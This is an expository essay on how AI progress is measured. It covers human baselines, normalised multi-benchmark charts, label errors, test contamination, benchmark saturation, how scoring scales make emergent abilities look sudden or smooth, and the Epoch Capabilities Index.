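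The people and the program also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar classes, such as breeds of dog (the contest has more than 120), and another quarter came from not knowing that a class existed. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, and the annotator never made that kind of mistake. A program can therefore score above the human baseline by learning dog breeds while still missing objects that any person would see.

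Baselines on other benchmarks vary even more. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reported that online workers got 34.5% right, and they estimated 89.8% for experts in each subject. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was above the online workers' score but less than half the expert estimate. Charts normally use the expert estimate as the human baseline, although no single person has scored that high in one sitting.

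### The chart of many benchmarks

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, put several benchmarks on one chart by rescaling them. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) added newer tests, and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* gave the chart a wide audience. The formula is

normalised score = (score − human) / (human − first score).

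The first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human baseline. Our World in Data multiplies these values by 100, so its lines start at −100.

Suppose the first model scored 60, the best model now scores 84 and people score 90. The normalised score is (84 − 90)/(90 − 60), or −0.20, which means that models have closed four fifths of the gap between the first model and people. If better-trained people score 95, the same model's normalised score drops to (84 − 95)/(95 − 60), or −0.31. With a human baseline of 84, it would be 0, which is human level.

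Our World in Data also renamed the lines. GLUE, a collection of short exercises such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, became "Language understanding". HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene, became "Predictive reasoning". A reader who sees a line called "Language understanding" cross zero will conclude much more than a GLUE result supports.

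Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to argue against this reading. They wrote that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple challenge examples, and proposed that people keep writing new questions that the latest models get wrong. In one such collection, the writer gives a statement that follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, and the model must identify which. Models that got over 90% on two older tests of this type could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of the new one, where guessing would get about 33%. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the writers kept trying until they found questions that similar models got wrong.

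### Why the newer lines look steeper

Kiela and colleagues also observed that models used to take decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely take a few years. On the chart, the old lines climb slowly and the recent ones rise steeply, though some of that steepness comes from the chart's formula. According to Contextual AI, scientists and publications have used the chart as a quick demonstration that progress is accelerating.

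A line's slope is the yearly gain in points divided by the gap between the first score and the human score. Suppose people score 90 on each of two tests, and models gain 6 points a year on both.

| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 60 | 78 |
| Distance to the human score | 30 points | 12 points |
| Rise on the chart per year | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Years to reach human level | 5 | 2 |

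The newer test's line is two and a half times as steep, although models improved at the same rate on both tests. It begins higher because its builders had a better model for their first result. This effect is weaker when builders choose questions that the best current models fail.

The choice of tests matters too. On Our World in Data's list of 12, only MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (recorded telephone conversations) are older than ImageNet, so the claim about decades is based on two tests. A benchmark from 2019 that will take 20 years to solve can appear only as an unfinished line on a chart that ends in 2023, and only if researchers keep reporting results on it.

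Of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nearly half couldn't supply a meaningful curve. Some of the missing curves exist elsewhere, because the source was Papers with Code, a public database of results that they estimated contained only about a third of the papers that had set records. They sorted 1,079 better-documented curves by shape. In 460 the record rose steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before rising suddenly. The famous tests on the many-benchmark chart are not a random sample of the benchmarks they collected.

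Still, models saturated some benchmarks surprisingly fast. The 2018 paper that introduced GLUE considered the benchmark beyond the methods of the time, but it was saturated within a year. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted no longer. Contextual AI notes that the curves then became slightly less steep, partly because testers had begun to give models a few examples of a task, or none, instead of training them on it.

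### Wrong labels

ImageNet's labels came from web searches, and although online workers then checked them, many are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels were errors in the validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually report accuracy.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set and got a higher figure, with about 12% of the original labels wrong. That includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, though each has only one original label.

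Somebody who labelled every picture correctly could therefore match the original key on at most 88% of images. The best systems of 2021 matched it on 91%, which they could do only by repeating some of its wrong answers. According to its published figures, EVA-02, a strong image classifier, matched the original key on about 43,940 of the images with a valid class. At most 42,570 of these matches came from images with a correct label. The other 1,370 or more came from the 4,150 images with a wrong one, so EVA-02 repeated the key's mistake on at least about a third of them. It had probably learned these mistakes from training pictures labelled in a similar way, though some are confusions that any viewer might make, such as mistaking one desert snake for another.

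Marking with the new key raised EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, but it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 5.1 points to 77.6%. The new key accepts any of several correct labels, so part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient marking.

The 12% figure rests on the judgement of annotators who weren't wildlife experts, could see suggestions from models as they worked, and are still checking the results. An earlier paper, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), combined five people's ratings of each proposed label and found no acceptable label for 3,163 images, or 6.3%. Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels range from 11% to 33%. Errors of this size can't explain the fall in the contest's error rate from 2011 to 2014, but they make the last few points of the curve, where models seemed to stop improving,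 close to meaningless.

### New test sets and leaked answers

Researchers had by then been tuning their networks against the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with the test. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures by the original procedure for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

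The models scored lower on the new pictures, but their order hardly changed, and a gain on the old test came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. The lower scores therefore don't prove that the old ones were inflated. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models' gains should have shrunk on the new ones. A progress curve drawn from the new pictures would be lower than the original and at least as steep.

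Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) traces a substantial part of it to a higher share of images with several valid labels, where a strict answer key marks some correct answers wrong. Wrong labels may also contribute. Volkov and colleagues found that when two very different models agreed on an image, the agreed answer contradicted the label 11.2% of the time in ImageNetV2, compared with 4.7% in their own relabelled version of ImageNet.

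Contamination is a more direct problem, and it is mostly one for language models, because their developers train them on text from much of the public web. If a share c of the questions has leaked and a model has memorised those answers, a model that would otherwise score p gets

observed score = p + c(1 − p).

With p = 60% and c = 20%, the observed score is 68%. The formula assumes perfect recall, but a model that has seen a question may gain much less from it.

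A new test can show how much contamination has inflated scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, as they would if they had partly memorised the old ones. The frontier models of the time showed little sign of this, so contamination doesn't account for the rise in their GSM8K scores.

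### Errors among the hard questions

Wrong labels cause a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong, and a model's answers match the labels on 95% of the correctly labelled questions and 30% of the mislabelled ones. The model is marked wrong on 4.75% of the test because of its own mistakes (5% of 95%) and on 3.5% because of wrong labels (70% of 5%), so wrong labels cause 42% of its failures. If the model improves to 99% on the correctly labelled questions, its own mistakes fall to 0.95% of the test, and wrong labels cause 79% of its failures.

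Anyone who builds a harder benchmark by keeping the questions that models fail will also collect labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of difficult pictures, have a wrong label. For about half of the test, the estimate depends on a single volunteer, who saw some images twice and gave the same answer both times for all 12 that they could decide on both occasions. The volunteer could still be consistently wrong, and correcting for their likely errors raises the estimate to 44%.

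Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults from open-source software projects, in which a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed, which the technology site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct repairs. According to the summary in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), some tests were too narrow and others too wide. A narrow test may accept only one way of writing the repair, and a wide one may check for things the task never asked for.

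The 59.4% applies to the tasks that were hard for models, and is weak evidence about the other 362. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If only the project's own repair could pass them, a model working only from the task descriptions could not score above 83.6%. The real limit is higher, since the tests may accept some other correct repairs. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a badly written test. A gain of a few points near the limit might therefore come from better programming or from better recall. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

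### Saturation

A benchmark can stop being useful even if all its answers are correct. Once the best models score about the same, it no longer shows which is better. Akhtar and colleagues studied how often this happens, using 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

The saturation index, e^(−R²), is 1 if the top five scores are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. The index was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of them.

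The number 29 depends heavily on how one calculates the uncertainty. The standard error of a score normally shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows. Some of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want these to dominate, so they used the square root of n instead of n. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. With the square root, the test counts as if it had 100 questions, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, so the benchmark is highly saturated. With the full 10,000, R is 4.9 and the index is practically zero. When the researchers switched from the square root to the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated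 than about how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't check whether scores are high. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 20% would count as saturating the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that they often can't distinguish it from true saturation.

Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is built: more questions mean a smaller standard error and a larger R. Tests assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. There was no clear difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

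Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with private test questions and those with public ones, and rejected the hypothesis that privacy makes benchmarks last longer. This is their most surprising finding, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four had saturated. Even that result would therefore have been weak evidence that privacy helps, and the study can't rule out a sizeable benefit.

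Keeping a benchmark secret stops models from memorising the answers, but it can't prevent saturation forever, because models also get better at the subject. Saturation is a success when it happens for this reason.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, whose answers a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest, research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

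The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the June correction, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors are unlikely to account for much of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable as marked in 2025, a score of 5% on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

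The errors would have distorted the top of the curve more. Under the same assumption, a model able to solve 97.6% of the sound problems would have scored only about 57% on the faulty set. Later models would have plateaued at about the same score, and people could easily have mistaken the plateau for a limit of AI in mathematics.

Some caution is warranted because OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to a large part of its problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a separate set and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the rest. A score for Astra on the held-back problems alone would be better evidence than the overall figure, but it would rest on very few problems, since there are only 43 in total, each worth 2.3 points.

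## How the scoring scale makes progress look sudden or smooth

The same accurate benchmark scores can make progress look sudden, steady or nearly finished, depending on the scale of the vertical axis. The table shows invented scores for six successive models on one test, with each score also expressed as an error rate and as log-odds. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the share of right answers, p, divided by the share of wrong ones.

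| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Share of errors removed | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% | – | −3.9 | – |
| B | 10% | 90% | 8% | −2.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 44% | 0 | 2.2 |
| D | 90% | 10% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| E | 98% | 2% | 80% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| F | 99% | 1% | 50% | 4.6 | 0.7 |

On a chart of accuracy, the line climbs steeply from B to D and then flattens, and the step from 98% to 99% is almost too small to see. On a chart of the error rate with a logarithmic axis, the line changes little across the early models and much more across the later ones. The step from 98% to 99% halves the errors, so it looks slightly larger than the step from 10% to 50%. On a log-odds scale, the first four steps are similar in size, so the line is nearly straight until it becomes less steep at the end.

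Accuracy suits someone who wants to know how many more tasks out of 100 a model will complete. The error rate is more useful to someone who has to find and fix the mistakes, because model F makes half as many mistakes as model E. Log-odds are useful for comparing gains in different parts of the range. Elo ratings use the same scale, with 400 points for each tenfold rise in the odds. Going from 98% to 99% raises the odds from 49:1 to 99:1, which adds about 122 Elo points, while going from 50% to 51% adds about 7.

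AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest looks less exceptional on a log-odds scale. The odds of a right answer rose 1.77-fold that year and 1.85-fold in 2014, so the two gains are about equal.

The logarithmic scales also magnify noise near the ends. If two models score 98% and 99% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the one-point gap has a standard error of about half a point, so it could easily be luck. A perfect score has no finite position on either scale.

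### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about sudden progress concerns charts with model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above that level, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

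"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" listed more than twenty cases of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, until the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

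The model size at which an ability appears varies between model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) models performed close to chance. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### When every step has to be right

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Language models write one token at a time, and their accuracy on single tokens may improve smoothly with size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and mistakes are independent, then

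chance of a right answer = p^L,

where p is the chance of getting one token right. The same formula applies to a task with L steps. The table compares a 20-step answer with an invented benchmark that has equal numbers of 1-step, 5-step, 20-step and 100-step tasks.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of right steps out of 20 | All 20 steps right | Average score on the mixed benchmark |
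|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 78% |

The improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 is the largest in the first column, but it hardly affects the share of complete answers. The much smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises that share from 12% to 82%. On a 100-step task, even the step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of getting every step right from 13% to 37%. The mixed benchmark improves more gradually than the 20-step task because its short tasks become feasible long before its long ones.

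Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a 0.80 chance of getting each step right gets about 1% of the 20-step answers right, so on a test of 50 questions it would score zero more than half the time. Large gaps between model sizes also matter. Each of the three main PaLM models was about eight times as large as the one before, and with so few points, a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump.

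The formula is only approximate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this scale, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were sometimes exactly right, so their accuracy was low but not zero.

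The researchers next examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases used one of two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two measures. Comparing different measures on the same tasks gives better evidence. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

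For the third test, the researchers created apparent jumps on purpose. Image classifiers recognised handwritten digits more accurately as they grew, but they appeared to gain the skill suddenly when a success required getting several images in a row right. Other networks, which compress and reconstruct photographs, seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

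These tests show that scoring can create a jump, and that it did so in some famous cases. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact matching could make steady gains look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer improved while the models' scores stayed near chance.

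### Thresholds that matter to users

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that exact scores often measure what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and an answer of 37 doesn't help them, even if it would earn partial credit. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares the situation to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when that height is around one metre.

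Both descriptions of the athlete are correct. A race organiser should look at the share of hurdles cleared, and a coach who wants to know whether training works should look at the height. The same choice applies to AI, though many tasks have a less strict threshold for success than arithmetic. A program with one fault that takes a minute to repair may still be useful, while a proof with one false step may be worthless.

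### Jumps that remain on continuous scales

Some jumps appear even without all-or-nothing scoring. Wei points to a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even the model's loss curve bends sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss on ordinary text fell below the same threshold. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps but not these, so its effect depends on the models and tasks.

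Chance during training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter language model to random values 80 times and trained each resulting version on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached at least about 25% almost regardless of the random values. The same two groups appeared in the loss, so the accuracy scale did not cause the split.

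In related experiments with addition, the share of successful runs generally increased gradually with model size. Researchers who train only one model of each size can't see this increase. If one size fails and the next succeeds, they may conclude that the ability requires the larger model, even though the smaller one would have succeeded with a different random seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same moment, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transferred these attention patterns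 into the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

Probability is a poor scale near zero, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on a linear axis. However, Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial puzzles and plotted the loss, which is logarithmic, and the loss still stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply.

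There is therefore good evidence for real jumps within a training run, at least for narrow skills in small models. This doesn't mean that frontier models improve in jumps from year to year, because a large model learns many skills at different times, and its average score can rise smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps.

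### Predicting the score beforehand

A smooth curve found after the fact doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the jump. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained which measures would show abrupt improvement, or when. Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into simple steps until they have solved it.

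The loss on ordinary text is much easier to predict from smaller models than task scores are. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. Its answer changes from right to wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than before. On the ARC Challenge science test, the logarithm of the right option's probability was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities to compare the options, this was true of only 40%. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation.

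*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved in a regular way as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute. If Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing where necessary, and C is training compute, their formula is

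−ln Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. With α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model at 2% would then go to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88% over five such increases, so a single smooth law produces a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off.

The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The researchers fitted the formula without models that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The result therefore applies to abilities that have already begun to show, and is little help in predicting when a model will first do better than guessing.

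*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for signs of ability before a model can solve a task. The method feeds the model an expert's solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and measures how well the model predicts each token. A weak model may never finish a proof on its own but still rank the expert's next step among its most likely continuations. Over an 18-fold range of compute within training runs, forecasts based on such measures had about half the error of the alternatives. The method needs good solutions, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

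Post-training also makes a model's abilities harder to predict from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can perform very differently because post-training draws out their abilities to different degrees.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Accuracy, error rate and log-odds always rank models in the same order, so a model that beats another or passes the human baseline on one of these scales also does so on the other two. Switching to partial credit can change the order, because a model that often makes one small mistake may overtake a model whose answers are either perfect or entirely wrong.

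Claims about the speed of progress are fragile because they depend on the scoring scale. "Progress was fastest in 2012" or "progress is slowing" may be true in percentage points but false in log-odds, so such claims mean little without a stated scale. A flat line near zero is also weak evidence that nothing is improving, since models may be getting better at every step of a task they can't yet finish.

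Models can go from rarely to usually completing a particular task even if the underlying skill grew steadily, so researchers need more evidence to show that the skill itself appeared suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact matching with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts. The experiments with random starts suggest also training several models of each size.

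The rise in scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6% is large on any scale, even allowing for the corrections to the test. It is a gain of about 93 percentage points, a 40-fold fall in the error rate and a more than 700-fold rise in the odds of a correct answer. Whether the rise was sudden or steady depends on the scores in between.

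## Indices that join many benchmarks

No single benchmark can record a decade of progress in deep learning, because hard tests can't separate weak models and easy tests become saturated. OpenAI's original GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

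A chart of many benchmarks is a set of short curves that nobody can join by eye. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of a reader who sees a curve of speech recognition scores in 2013. That reader might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. An index is meant to solve this problem by giving every model one number, whichever benchmarks it was tested on.

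### Trackers and weighted averages

The early collections charted each benchmark separately. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started a public tracker of benchmark results taken from research papers. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that began the same year, publishes benchmark curves alongside figures on investment, publications and jobs. Papers with Code, the database that Ott and colleagues used for their study of saturation, was much larger and relied on volunteers to enter results. Meta, which had owned it since 2019, closed it in July 2025. All three could show improvement on particular tests, but not how much models had improved overall.

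The simplest way to get an overall number is a weighted average, which is how Artificial Analysis builds its index. The company averages each model's results on the same set of tests, using weights it has chosen. The ranking can depend on those weights. If one model scores 90% and 50% on two tests and another scores 65% and 70%, the first model leads 70% to 67.5% with equal weights. If the second test counts double, the first model trails 63.3% to 68.3%.

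Replacing a saturated test also makes an index's new averages incomparable with its old ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on one test and 70% on another, for an average of 80%. If a harder test on which it scores 30% replaces the first, its average drops to 50%, though the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 4.3 in September 2026, and scores from different versions shouldn't be plotted as one line. A long series would require running every new set of tests on the old models, some of which are no longer available.

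### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for keeping the same scale as the tests change. The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains. The researchers came from Epoch and Google DeepMind. DeepMind paid for the work, and the index includes its models.

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so more than 80% of the cells were empty. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use the same setup for every model, and others came from outside sources with varying setups. Where a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers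 kept the highest.

They then assumed that each model m has a capability, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with the benchmark in the place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how varied the questions are. If they are all about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the slope is steep. In terms of log-odds, the equation is a straight line:

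ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b(C_m − D_b).

A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Its zero is arbitrary, as in Elo ratings, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which leaves 253 numbers to estimate.

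| Model | Capability | Share of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 47% |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 65% |
| o3 (high setting) | 2.51 | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 100% |

On this scale, GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's. On the public index, which uses different units, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, or 19% more. Neither percentage is meaningful because each scale's zero point is arbitrary, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so o1 was about two thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on either one.

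### An example with one overlap

Suppose an older model takes an easy test and a hard one, and a newer model takes only the hard one. The easy test is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The older model scores 88% on it, which is a log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2.

On the hard test the older model scores 12%, a log-odds of −2. If that test has a slope of 2, then −2 = 2 × (2 − D), and its difficulty is 3. The newer model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, one unit above the older model's. The equation predicts a score of about 95% for the newer model on the easy test, which it never took. The older model's 12% is the only link between the two tests, and without it the newer model's capability could not be determined.

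The example assumes we know the slope of the hard test. Three scores can't determine four unknowns (two capabilities, one difficulty and one slope), so other slopes would fit these scores equally well.

| Assumed slope of the hard test | Its difficulty | Newer model's capability | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Scores from another model on both tests would determine the slope. If that model scored 92.4% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, its capability would be 2.5 and its log-odds on the hard test −1, so the slope would be 2. If it scored one percentage point higher on the easy test, the slope would be about 1.5 and the newer model's lead would be 1.3 instead of 1.0. Scores near the ceiling are therefore a poor basis for linking tests, and the method needs many models that score in the middle range of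 more than one benchmark.

The same weakness affects the newest benchmarks in Epoch's data. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates overstate how hard these benchmarks are.

### What one number leaves out

To check the fit, the researchers repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 but not to rank models of similar ability. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

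Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses pictures, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed almost the same data while allowing for more than one dimension. The most important dimension was close to the general capability score, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", distinguished models that are good at code but weak at images and mathematics. Programming tests are therefore a better guide than the index for someone choosing a model for programming.

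Equal steps on the scale don't correspond to equal amounts of anything a user would recognise. Different tests measure the steps from 1.6 to 2.1 and from 2.6 to 3.1, and how the two compare depends on the shape of the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the S-curve, and these predicted the scores about equally well, so the data provide little reason to prefer either shape. The scale also doesn't account for price or speed.

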